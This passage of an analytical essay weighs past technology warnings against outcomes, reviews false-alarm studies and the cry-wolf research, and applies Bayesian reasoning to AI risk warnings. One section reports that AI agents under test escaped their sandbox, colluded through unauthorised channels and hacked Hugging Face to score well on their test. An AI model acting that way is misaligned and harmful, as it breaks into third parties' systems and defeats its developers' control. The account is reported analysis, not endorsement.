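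She also separated predictions from proposals for regulation. One non-profit had recommended strict rules, including outside audits, for models above a certain size, which a freely available Meta model had already exceeded. She thought the threshold was too low but did not count the proposal as a failed prediction. That is reasonable, since a precaution can make sense even when the harm is unlikely. Still, anyone who proposes strict rules for models of a certain size must think those models carry a substantial risk. If many larger models turn out to be harmless, the proposer probably misjudged where the danger begins.

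Critics reasonably object that a warning with no date can't be proved wrong. One of them compared it to a doctor who says a drug will be harmful at some dose. The patient keeps taking more without ill effects, and each time the doctor says the next dose could be the dangerous one. At some point the doctor should consider that the drug may be safe. The objection applies to the two documents of 2023, whose signatories can't take credit for not having been proved wrong. However, a warning without a date can still be true, just as the doctor could still be right about the drug.

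In 2023 Hinton said that AI more intelligent than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. The writer who searched for failed predictions thinks it will be fair to say that her own side cried wolf if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI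 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other outside systems.

At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied what the agents had done. METR's August report says that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

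Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers to help them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, they attacked Hugging Face in order to do well on the test.

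Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's staff had set up the tests incorrectly, so human error was part of the cause.

These incidents bear out the central part of Wiener's warning. OpenAI's researchers wanted to measure the agents' skills within a closed environment, but the agents tried to succeed in the test by means the researchers had forbidden. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) as of security.

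Wiener's point about speed fits less well, because OpenAI had time to intervene. The agents did act faster than people could respond during the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. But the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that METR and Redwood could not independently examine those earlier months because OpenAI had asked them to review only events between 7 and 13 July.

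The incidents are weaker evidence for the warnings of extinction. The agents were doing security tests in which hacking was the task, with some safeguards turned off, so their behaviour may not be typical of AI in ordinary use. They did limited damage, and people were able to stop them. However, the closed environment was meant to prevent this kind of behaviour, and it failed at one of the world's leading AI companies. AI agents have now evaded their developers' controls, but it is still unknown whether future agents could do so in a way that nobody can stop.

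## What the cases have in common and whether they are a fair sample

Several of the seven cases contain more than one warning, and those warnings often ended differently, so each has its own row below.

| Case | Who warned | Date due | Capability claim | Harm claim | Prevention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textiles | Mortimer (1772), Nottingham knitters (1812) | None given | Machines already existed | Workers lose their living | Little that helped | True for some people but not in total |
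| American automation | Norbert Wiener (1949) | 1959–69 | Factories without employees | Unemployment worse than in the 1930s | None needed | The machine came late |
| | Kennedy and others (1961) | Already under way | Machines replace particular workers | Those workers lose their jobs | Retraining | True for some people but not in total |
| | Triple Revolution committee (1964) | Already under way | Computers make workers unnecessary | Unemployment that ordinary policy can't cure | A tax cut | The harm did not follow |
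| Robots and jobs | Frey and Osborne (2013) | About 2033 | Machines could do 47% of American jobs | No figure for lost jobs | Too early to say | Not yet due |
| | Frey and Osborne, on lorries (2013) | "Soon" | Lorries drive themselves | Drivers lose their jobs | None needed | The machine came late |
| | Hinton (2016) | 2021, perhaps 2026 | AI reads scans better than radiologists | No work for new radiologists | None | The harm did not follow |
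| Year 2000 | Engineers, press, survivalists | 1 January 2000 | Embedded chips fail | Power cuts, social breakdown | Repairs, but few chips had serious faults | The harm did not follow |
| | Engineers | 1 January 2000 | Large office systems misread dates | Failed payments, lost records | Extensive repairs | The harm was averted, at least in part |
| Nanorobots | Drexler (1986), Joy (2000) | None from Drexler; others said 2010–15 | Machines copy themselves | Destruction of the living world | None that mattered | The machine came late, if it ever comes |
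| Cockpits | Wiener and Curry (1980), Bainbridge (1983) | None given | Autopilots already existed | Pilots unready to take over | Training and redesign, often after crashes | Borne out |
| AI | Norbert Wiener (1960) | None given | Machines act too fast for people to correct | They pursue a goal nobody wanted | Safeguards that failed | Borne out in its central part |
| | OpenAI, on GPT-2 (2019) | None given | Software writes convincing text | A flood of fake news and spam | A nine-month delay | The harm did not follow |
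| | World Economic Forum and others (2024) | 2024 elections | Cheap, convincing fakes | Destabilised elections | Some rules and fines | The harm mostly did not follow |
| | Researchers and executives (2023), Coxon and Hubinger (2026) | None, or about 2030–36 | AI escapes human control | Human extinction | Under way | Not yet due |

Two of the fifteen warnings are not yet due, and eight of the other thirteen were false alarms. In three of those eight the machine came later than predicted, and in the other five the harm did not follow. Two warnings came true for some people while the totals improved, two proved correct, and in one case repairs probably prevented the harm. No one should quote eight out of thirteen as a general rate, because it depends on how one divides the cases. Counting the year 2000 problem as one warning, for example, would merge a false alarm with a success.

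The people who warned of the three late machines all misjudged the engineering, and nobody yet knows whether they were right about the harm. Four of the eight warnings about machines that already existed came true at least in part or led to useful repairs, compared with one of the five about future machines. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but the difference makes sense, because someone who warns about an existing machine doesn't have to predict the engineering as well as the harm.

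The warnings that came true also concerned limited harms, such as the ruin of a trade or a pilot's inability to take over from the automation. The predictions of general collapse have either proved wrong or concern a time that hasn't arrived yet.

The prevention paradox, in which a warning looks false because precautions worked, explains few of the eight false alarms. Precautions probably prevented real damage to office systems in 2000, and fear of punishment may have discouraged some deception in 2024. The tax cut of 1964 did lower unemployment, but the Triple Revolution committee had said that such remedies would no longer work, so its warning was still wrong. Precautions do not explain why the predictions about radiologists and GPT-2 failed.

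### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

The seven cases are famous, so they may be unusual. A better test is to collect the examples that critics have called false alarms and check every one. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) did this for health and environmental rules. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) later gave a fuller account in a volume for the European Environment Agency.

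The paper tested a common objection to the precautionary principle, that it leads to many needless rules. The principle is that authorities should act against a serious suspected danger before they have proof. An earlier volume in the same series contained only misses, cases where people gave early warnings and nobody acted. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

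Hansen and Tickner's definition of a regulatory false positive has two parts. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and imposed a measure to reduce it, such as a ban or a warning label. Second, later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. "High confidence" means 67–95% on the scale they borrowed from climate scientists.

They first searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few books. Then they looked up what international bodies such as the World Health Organization had concluded about each. If there was no recent international review, they turned to national agencies, then to scientific journals if that failed. When expert bodies disagreed, they tended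 not to call the case a false positive.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

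Nuclear power is in the fourth group because critics considered accidents and radiation leaks but not radioactive waste. Nitrites can help form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators therefore required meat producers to use less nitrite instead of banning it.

All four regulatory false positives are American. In 1976 a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the vaccinations after about 40 million people because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease.

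Regulators also required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't appear to operate in people. They were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria, despite evidence that it was safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided that the country should plant extra maize because it expected a repeat of the previous year's blight. The blight returned but did much less damage.

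### What four out of 88 means

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". But they counted mistaken government actions, and a warning can be wrong without any government acting on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, since large studies found no link. It is not one of the four because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided cases were groundless, the number of false alarms would be

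4 + 11 + 32 = 47,

or 53% of the list. The true share is probably well below that, but the study can't tell us how far below.

The low count may also reflect how regulators work. Hansen and Tickner point out that American and European agencies have to meet many legal requirements before they act, and that industries can challenge their decisions. Weak warnings therefore seldom lead to a rule. An agency that acts only when it is nearly certain will impose few needless rules, but it will also miss dangers.

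Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, strongly approved of counting such cases but objected to the criteria. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, statistical associations as proven causes, and assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that dioxin was harming them. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why so few false positives remained.

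Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might get slightly different numbers. They still stand by their main finding and say they have described their method so that others can repeat it.

Being open about a method doesn't answer an objection to its criteria, and some of the labels do look doubtful. The list includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, among the real risks, although American food regulators regard it as generally safe. But Cox's objection can't discredit all 28 real risks, which include the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from other people's smoke. Acid rain is another real risk, though critics still cite it as a panic. An American government assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests,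 but found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. So the figure of four is unreliable, but the study shows that critics' lists of false alarms contain some real dangers.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University began with a fairer list. It came from Edward Lawless's 1977 book about public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. Lawless chose the cases because they were controversial, when the outcome of many was still uncertain. Mazur went back to 31 of them a generation later. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in which he published the results.

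Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time judge which warnings to believe. The true ones more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners. They were also more likely to appear when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity did not distinguish true warnings from false ones.

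The first of these signs fits the cockpit warnings, which appeared in ordinary research papers, and Hinton's bad advice about radiologists, which was a remark at a conference. It fits Frey and Osborne less well, since they made their mistake about lorries in a research paper from Oxford. Mazur's own material includes an exception, Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist, shortly after two other scares, and was right about the harm to wildlife.

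Careful researchers can classify the same warning differently. In 1959, reports of a cancer-causing weedkiller on cranberries alarmed Americans. *Resources* calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner classify it as undecided.

None of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases concerns automation. The closest are computer screens and mobile phones, which people suspected of damaging health. There are also three reasons not to apply either study's percentages to machines. Toxicologists can test a chemical on rats, but economists can't run a controlled experiment on a whole country's use of robots. Most of the health warnings concerned substances or products already in use, so few of them could have failed because the technology arrived later than predicted. And governments restricted hardly any of the machines in the seven cases, so Hansen and Tickner would have to classify nearly all the false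 alarms in those cases as alarms without regulation.

### How lists of false alarms become skewed

Most lists of past panics are much less careful. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One example is a 1964 claim in *The New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, when it was actually entering an age of obesity. The contrast is funny, which makes people more likely to repeat the example. But governments and foundations spent the following years spreading high-yield wheat and rice, partly because they feared famine. The list also includes a 2019 prediction about how deadly the next pandemic would be. Whatever was wrong with that prediction, a pandemic began within a year and killed millions of people.

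Anyone compiling a list also has to choose which version of each warning to score. Survivalists expected the year 2000 problem to end the world as we know it, while Anderson gave serious national disruption in Britain a 5% chance. Newspapers reported Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of job losses, which the two researchers had not made. In both cases the most extreme version was also the best known, so a writer could pick it without meaning to mislead.

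Some of the warnings on the lists were partly right. The blogger algon33 goes through several standard examples and concludes that the "doomers" were right that machines would put textile workers out of work, that books would make people worse at reciting long poems from memory, and that coffee houses would become meeting places for revolutionaries. The ruin of the handloom weavers supports the first claim, but the blogger offers no evidence for the other two, or for a much larger claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. This approach is also biased, because almost any warning comes true if every change a past critic would have disliked counts as harm.

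By definition, these lists leave out harms that nobody warned about. Even the two 737 MAX crashes appear in the record of the seven cases only because Bainbridge had written in general terms about designers' errors 35 years earlier.

### Extinctions leave no historians

No list could contain a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. In one of their examples, a disaster has a 50% chance of happening over some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. The disaster strikes 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets that escaped, there are 550 with anybody left to study history. The share of them with the disaster in their past is

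50 ÷ 550 ≈ 9.1%.

Historians who estimated the risk from their own planets' records would get about 9.1% on average, when the real risk was 50%. If nobody could survive the disaster, no historian would find one in the records, however common it was.

Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, and their argument is disputed. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas agrees that we could not discover a disaster in our own past that would have prevented us from existing, but he denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. One reason to doubt the bias is that our survival is itself evidence that deadly disasters are rare, since we are more likely to be here if they are.

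Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, since otherwise nobody would be here to check it. This would be true even if some of the dangers had been serious. Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative because people survive to report them.

### A dataset that nobody seems to have built

marcel2, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a dataset of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. It would record, among other things, whether several people working on the technology had thought it dangerous, and whether the claim could have withstood scrutiny at the time, without hindsight. The author suggested spending up to $20,000 on researchers to compile it, after asking several people in AI safety and finding nobody who knew of one. No such dataset appears to exist as of October 2026. The two studies of health warnings are the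 nearest thing to it.

The opinion of the people who built a technology may be less useful than the proposal assumes. Hinton had helped to invent the method behind the software that reads scans, and OpenAI had built GPT-2, but both raised false alarms. Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of automatic control, was wrong in 1949 and largely right in 1960. The seven cases suggest that researchers would also need to record:

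- the original wording, with its date and any probability, so that nobody scores a headline by mistake
- the capability claim and the harm claim separately, each with its own deadline
- who was supposed to suffer, and what happened to those people as well as to the total
- what precautions people took, and how those who took none fared
- who said there was nothing to worry about, and whether they were right

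Choosing the entries would be harder, because researchers who search for warnings will mostly find the famous ones. They could instead start with a list of technologies, such as every major type of industrial machine since 1800, and search the records of each for warnings, reassurances and harms. They would then also find harms that nobody had predicted. To keep hindsight out, one group could judge the quality of each argument using only documents from the time, and a second group could then look up what happened.

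## How far a record of false alarms should lower trust

People have to decide how seriously to take a new warning about technology even though the record of past warnings is incomplete. Sceptics think the known false alarms are reason enough to discount it. Whether they are right depends both on how often warnings have been wrong and on how often people warn about technologies that are dangerous.

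### The panic cycle

Grady and Castro made the sceptical case in May 2023 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Their argument is stronger than a list of fears that came to nothing, because they also explain why people would raise the alarm about almost any new technology. Established industries want to keep out competition. In 1942, for example, the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings. Elites dislike ordinary people gaining access to something that used to be exclusive. Campaigners need donations and newspapers need readers. None of these motives depends on whether the technology is dangerous, so if they produce most warnings, a warning is very weak evidence of danger.

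People have readily blamed new media for all sorts of troubles. In 1927 a physician at Heidelberg held the jazz age responsible for tooth decay. In 1916 Herbert Samuel, the British home secretary, said that films had caused much of a recent rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he was home secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. People also forget old panics. Newspapers once said that bicycles drove people insane, but the technology critic Tristan Harris claimed that nobody got upset about them.

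Grady and Castro accept that many past concerns were legitimate, and that some harms failed to appear because society adapted. They still advise lawmakers to put off new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic reaches its last stage. This is poor advice if the technology is dangerous, because lawmakers would still be waiting when the harm came. Grady and Castro would allow rules against "actual harms", which is enough if the first harms are small and reversible.

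The cycle also has no set length. In their account, the fear of printed books began with a fifteenth-century abbot and did not fade until the twentieth century. They placed generative AI in the "rising panic" stage in 2023, and no amount of alarm since then could prove them wrong. They make a good case that much public alarm has little to do with danger. But their main examples all turned out well, so they can't show that people warn as often about harmless technologies as about dangerous ones.

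### The coffee comparison

Some people make the sceptical argument from a single example. In 1675 Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses because he thought people were using them to spread malicious reports about his government. These sceptics argue that since coffee turned out to be fine, AI will be too.

One failed warning proves almost nothing, though. Everybody knows that some fears have been groundless, and anyone who looks for an example will find one, however dangerous new technologies generally are. Somebody else could cite tobacco or leaded petrol, which did enormous harm before governments restricted them. Anyone drawing a general rule from coffee would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Coffee is also a flawed example, because the king feared political trouble, and coffee houses did sometimes cause it. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins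 called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before a crowd stormed the Bastille.

People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that eminent experts can be wrong about what is possible, but it is hardly evidence that any other machine doubted by experts will work.

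A warning can be worth hearing even if needless panics far outnumber ignored dangers, so the objection to the coffee comparison, though sound, relies on a slightly wrong test.

### What a warning does to the probability

As an invented example, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that people warn about 90% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
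|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warns | 45 | 475 | 520 |
| Nobody warns | 5 | 475 | 480 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If somebody warns about a technology, the probability that it is dangerous is

45 ÷ 520 ≈ 8.7%.

About 91% of the warnings, 475 in all, are therefore false. Yet a warning raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 5% to 8.7%. Without a warning, the probability falls to 5 ÷ 480, or about 1%. A technology that people warn about is more than eight times as likely to be dangerous as one that nobody warns about.

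The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often people warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. Here it is 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8. Now suppose that people panic about everything new, and warn about 90% of the harmless technologies too. The likelihood ratio is then 1. There are 900 warnings, of which 45 are true, and the probability after a warning is

45 ÷ 900 = 5%.

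Grady and Castro describe roughly this world. Warnings in it are worthless as evidence, but the danger is as likely as it was before them. A warning could make danger less likely only if it led to precautions, or if people warned more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones.

The share of false alarms is nearly the same in the two examples, at 91% when warnings are informative and 95% when they are worthless. We therefore can't tell from a long list of false alarms whether warnings are informative. To find out, we would need to know how many harmless technologies arrived without a warning, and lists of past panics leave those out.

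### The base rate

History matters more for the calculation's starting figure of 5%. If very few past technologies caused disasters, a new one probably won't either, and this is a stronger argument for sceptics to make. The table shows how the starting figure combines with the quality of the warning.

| Probability before the warning | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 1.8 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
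|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 8.7% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 71% |

A ratio of 10 would require a kind of warning that people seldom give about harmless technologies, such as one based on repeated tests. Mazur found that true warnings came more often from ordinary research, so the ratio probably varies with the source, and the record of newspaper scares is a poor basis for judging a careful warning.

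The starting figure depends on which past cases one compares the new technology with. The rate of disaster is about zero for books, records and films, but much higher for industrial materials such as asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The figure also depends on what counts as a disaster, because most powerful technologies have killed some people but none has killed everyone. Mazur's 18 valid warnings out of 31 can't serve as the starting figure, because people had already warned about all of his cases, and using that rate would count the warning twice.

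Even a spotless record leaves some doubt. Suppose that 100 comparable technologies have caused no disasters. If each had really had a 3% chance of causing one, the chance of getting through all 100 safely would have been

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%.

If each new technology carried a 3% risk of disaster, 100 in a row would still turn out safe about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, then, a record of 100 safe technologies rules out only risks above about 3%. Ruling out a 1% risk would take about 300 safe technologies, all comparable with the new one. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that extinction hasn't happened.

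### When a precaution pays

Nesse's rule for an animal that hears a possible lion also applies to technologies. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1%. In the example of 1,000 technologies, taking the precaution after all 520 warnings would cost 520 and prevent losses of 4,500, or 100 for each of the 45 correct warnings. If people warned about nearly everything, the precautions would cost 900 and prevent the same losses, so they would still be worth taking.

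The reliability of warnings hardly matters when a precaution is this cheap. It matters most for precautions of middling cost. A precaution that costs 6 is worth taking if the probability is above 6%. An informative warning raises the probability to 8.7%, which is enough to justify the precaution, but a worthless one leaves it at 5%. A precaution that costs 10 is not worth taking in either case. The threshold also rises if the precaution may not work, and it doubles if the precaution works only half the time, because the expected benefit is halved.

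Volcano forecasting is a real example of a warning system with many false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting program on old earthquake recordings to see what would have happened if officials had acted on its warnings. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the program would have given 40 false alarms. They estimate that closing the summit paths at each warning would have avoided about 90% of the losses, and that the 40 needless closures together would have cost about a tenth as much as the eruption.

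That estimate favors the program. It assumes that everyone obeys the warnings, covers only one eruption at Ontake, and uses a warning threshold that the researchers could choose with hindsight. It also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life, which Ardid and colleagues give as $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. An agency using the American figure could justify over four times as many false alarms to save one life as an agency using the New Zealand figure. The people who pay for precautions may also not be those who benefit. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, closures would have cost tour operators money and protected mainly visitors and guides.

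### Could a large enough loss justify anything?

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, which leads to a well-known objection. Suppose a precaution does as much harm as a million deaths. It would be worth taking against a danger to all 8 billion people alive if the probability of that danger were above 1 in 8,000. If one also counts 10^16 people who might live in the future, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 billion. Almost any crank's warning would then justify drastic action, and no record of failure could discredit it.

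The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story in which an unarmed mugger promises the mathematician Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make up for it.

Some philosophers reply that we should ignore probabilities below some tiny level. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Others cap how much any outcome can count. This stops huge numbers from dominating the decision, but it implies that saving more lives hardly matters beyond some point.

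A more practical reply is that the precaution might also cause a disaster. Stopping a technology could prevent us from discovering a cure for the next plague, and Grady and Castro argue that a pause in AI development would let hostile countries get ahead. When the probabilities on both sides are tiny and only guessed at, nobody can say which is larger, so the size of the loss doesn't settle what to do.

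The objection therefore works against anyone who relies only on the size of the loss. It is much weaker when there is good evidence for a probability of several per cent, since it is reasonable for homeowners to insure against fires that are much less likely than that. But the evidence has to support that probability, and a poor record of similar predictions is a fair reason to doubt that it does.

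### Do people stop listening?

False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from official tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found that a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, was associated with more tornado deaths and injuries. Injuries were 14% to 32% higher for each standard deviation increase in the ratio. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio between 1986 and 2004 reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. But they counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

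In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents within a month of a tornado event about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. In their data, an increase of 10 percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

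Most residents had barely noticed the false alarms. About 65% of them rated the frequency in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, even though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they didn't think had happened. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

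*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false tornado warnings in their counties did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. That share averaged about 87%, though residents guessed 39% on average. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of it. But people don't always do what they tell a survey they would do. The share of false warnings was also so high almost everywhere that the effect of a lower share would have been hard to detect.

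Japanese research on floods is just as mixed:

- Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 municipalities hit by floods in 2018. Those with more false alarms had more deaths, injuries and property damage. But the researchers had false-alarm ratios only for four prefectures, so any other difference between those four could explain the result.
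- Watanabe and colleagues surveyed 997 people in Kyushu for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (2026). Those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but their impressions bore no relation to the true ratio.
- Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi surveyed 419 people in Chiba for *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (2025), and found no significant effect on any kind of protective action.

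People may also stay home for reasons other than distrust. *Behavioral Fatigue* points out that carrying out an evacuation plan is exhausting, so some people may believe a second warning and still be unable to face leaving again.

The cry-wolf effect is probably real in some circumstances, but people don't simply stop listening after false alarms. Ardid and colleagues note that people still evacuate effectively for tsunami warnings, even though many are false. An agency also can't protect its reputation just by giving fewer warnings. Kotani and colleagues describe an American survey in which people who thought forecasters had missed more tornadoes also trusted the National Weather Service less.

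These studies describe how people react to false alarms, which may not be how they should react. If three in four tornado warnings are false, a warning still means a 25% chance of a tornado somewhere in the area, far higher than on an ordinary day, so ignoring the siren because of past false alarms is a mistake.

### Distrusting a person and distrusting a claim

All official tornado warnings in the United States come from one agency, and a factory's alarms all come from the same equipment. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that operators respond more slowly to an alarm that often goes off for no reason. This is understandable because whatever caused the last false alarm may well cause the next. But warnings about technology come from many people with different methods, so one person's mistakes are weak evidence about other people's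 warnings.

They can be strong evidence about that person. Suppose we don't know whether a forecaster is discerning, and warns about 90% of dangerous technologies and 50% of harmless ones, or is an alarmist who warns about everything. We start by thinking the two equally likely. The forecaster then warns about three technologies in a row that all turn out to be harmless. A discerning forecaster would do this with a probability of only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, whereas an alarmist would certainly do it. The probability that we are dealing with an alarmist is now

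1 ÷ (1 + 0.125) ≈ 89%.

If this person warns about a fourth technology, the probability that it is dangerous rises only from 5% to about 5.2%, instead of to 8.7%. The false alarms make the warning almost useless as evidence, but they don't make the technology any less likely to be dangerous. A warning from a second forecaster with a better record could still raise the probability.

The person's record also matters less when other people can check the claim. Chrysler's engineers did not need to know who had warned them about the year 2000, because they could set a plant's clock forward and see what failed. Nobody can directly test a personal estimate of the chance of extinction, so readers have to rely partly on the forecaster's judgement. Yudkowsky's failed dates for nanotechnology are therefore a reason to give his estimate for AI less weight, but not a reason to doubt METR's account of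 what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The same standard applies to people who offer reassurance. Rutherford's mistake about atomic power was a reason to trust his later opinions about it less, but not to reject his measurements. Judging a claim only by its author can mean missing a good warning. By 1970, the factories without employees that Norbert Wiener predicted had not appeared. A reader who dismissed him for that reason would also have dismissed his better warning, from 1960, about machines that pursue the wrong purpose.

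## Where the comparison with advanced AI holds and where it breaks down

False alarms about looms and robots help us judge warnings about AI only as far as AI resembles those machines. People who fear advanced AI usually say that it differs in six ways. Its own builders are giving the warning, and the possible harm is far greater. AI could replace people at almost everything they do, and a serious mistake might be impossible to repair. AI can also pursue a goal and get around obstacles, and the technology no longer seems to be arriving later than predicted.

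### Warnings from the people who build it

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary, a milder request than asking for a slowdown. OpenAI supported them, and said that progress may one day be so fast that the world has to pace it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

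In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gave a more detailed warning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI may soon do most of the research that goes into making better AI. Progress that would have taken years could then take months, and people could lose control of the resulting systems. Chan's 21 co-authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic. Clark said in 2019 that OpenAI was not yet sounding the alarm.

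Experts have given such warnings before. Norbert Wiener knew as much about automatic control as anyone alive in 1949, and the 1964 committee included two famous scholars, Pauling and Myrdal. Joy was chief scientist of a computer company in 2000. But Pauling and Myrdal did not build computers, Joy did not build nanorobots, and Wiener refused to work on the machines he feared. AI is unusual because hundreds of people are warning about a product they are still making. The closest earlier examples are Hinton's warning about radiologists and OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, and both were false alarms.

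A warning is more convincing if it goes against the speaker's interests. AI developers would lose money in a slowdown, but in CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis suggests that they may want attention, or rules that would burden smaller competitors. Frightening claims about a product can also impress investors. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest sale of shares ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. People who reassure the public have interests too. For example, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposed the calls for a slowdown.

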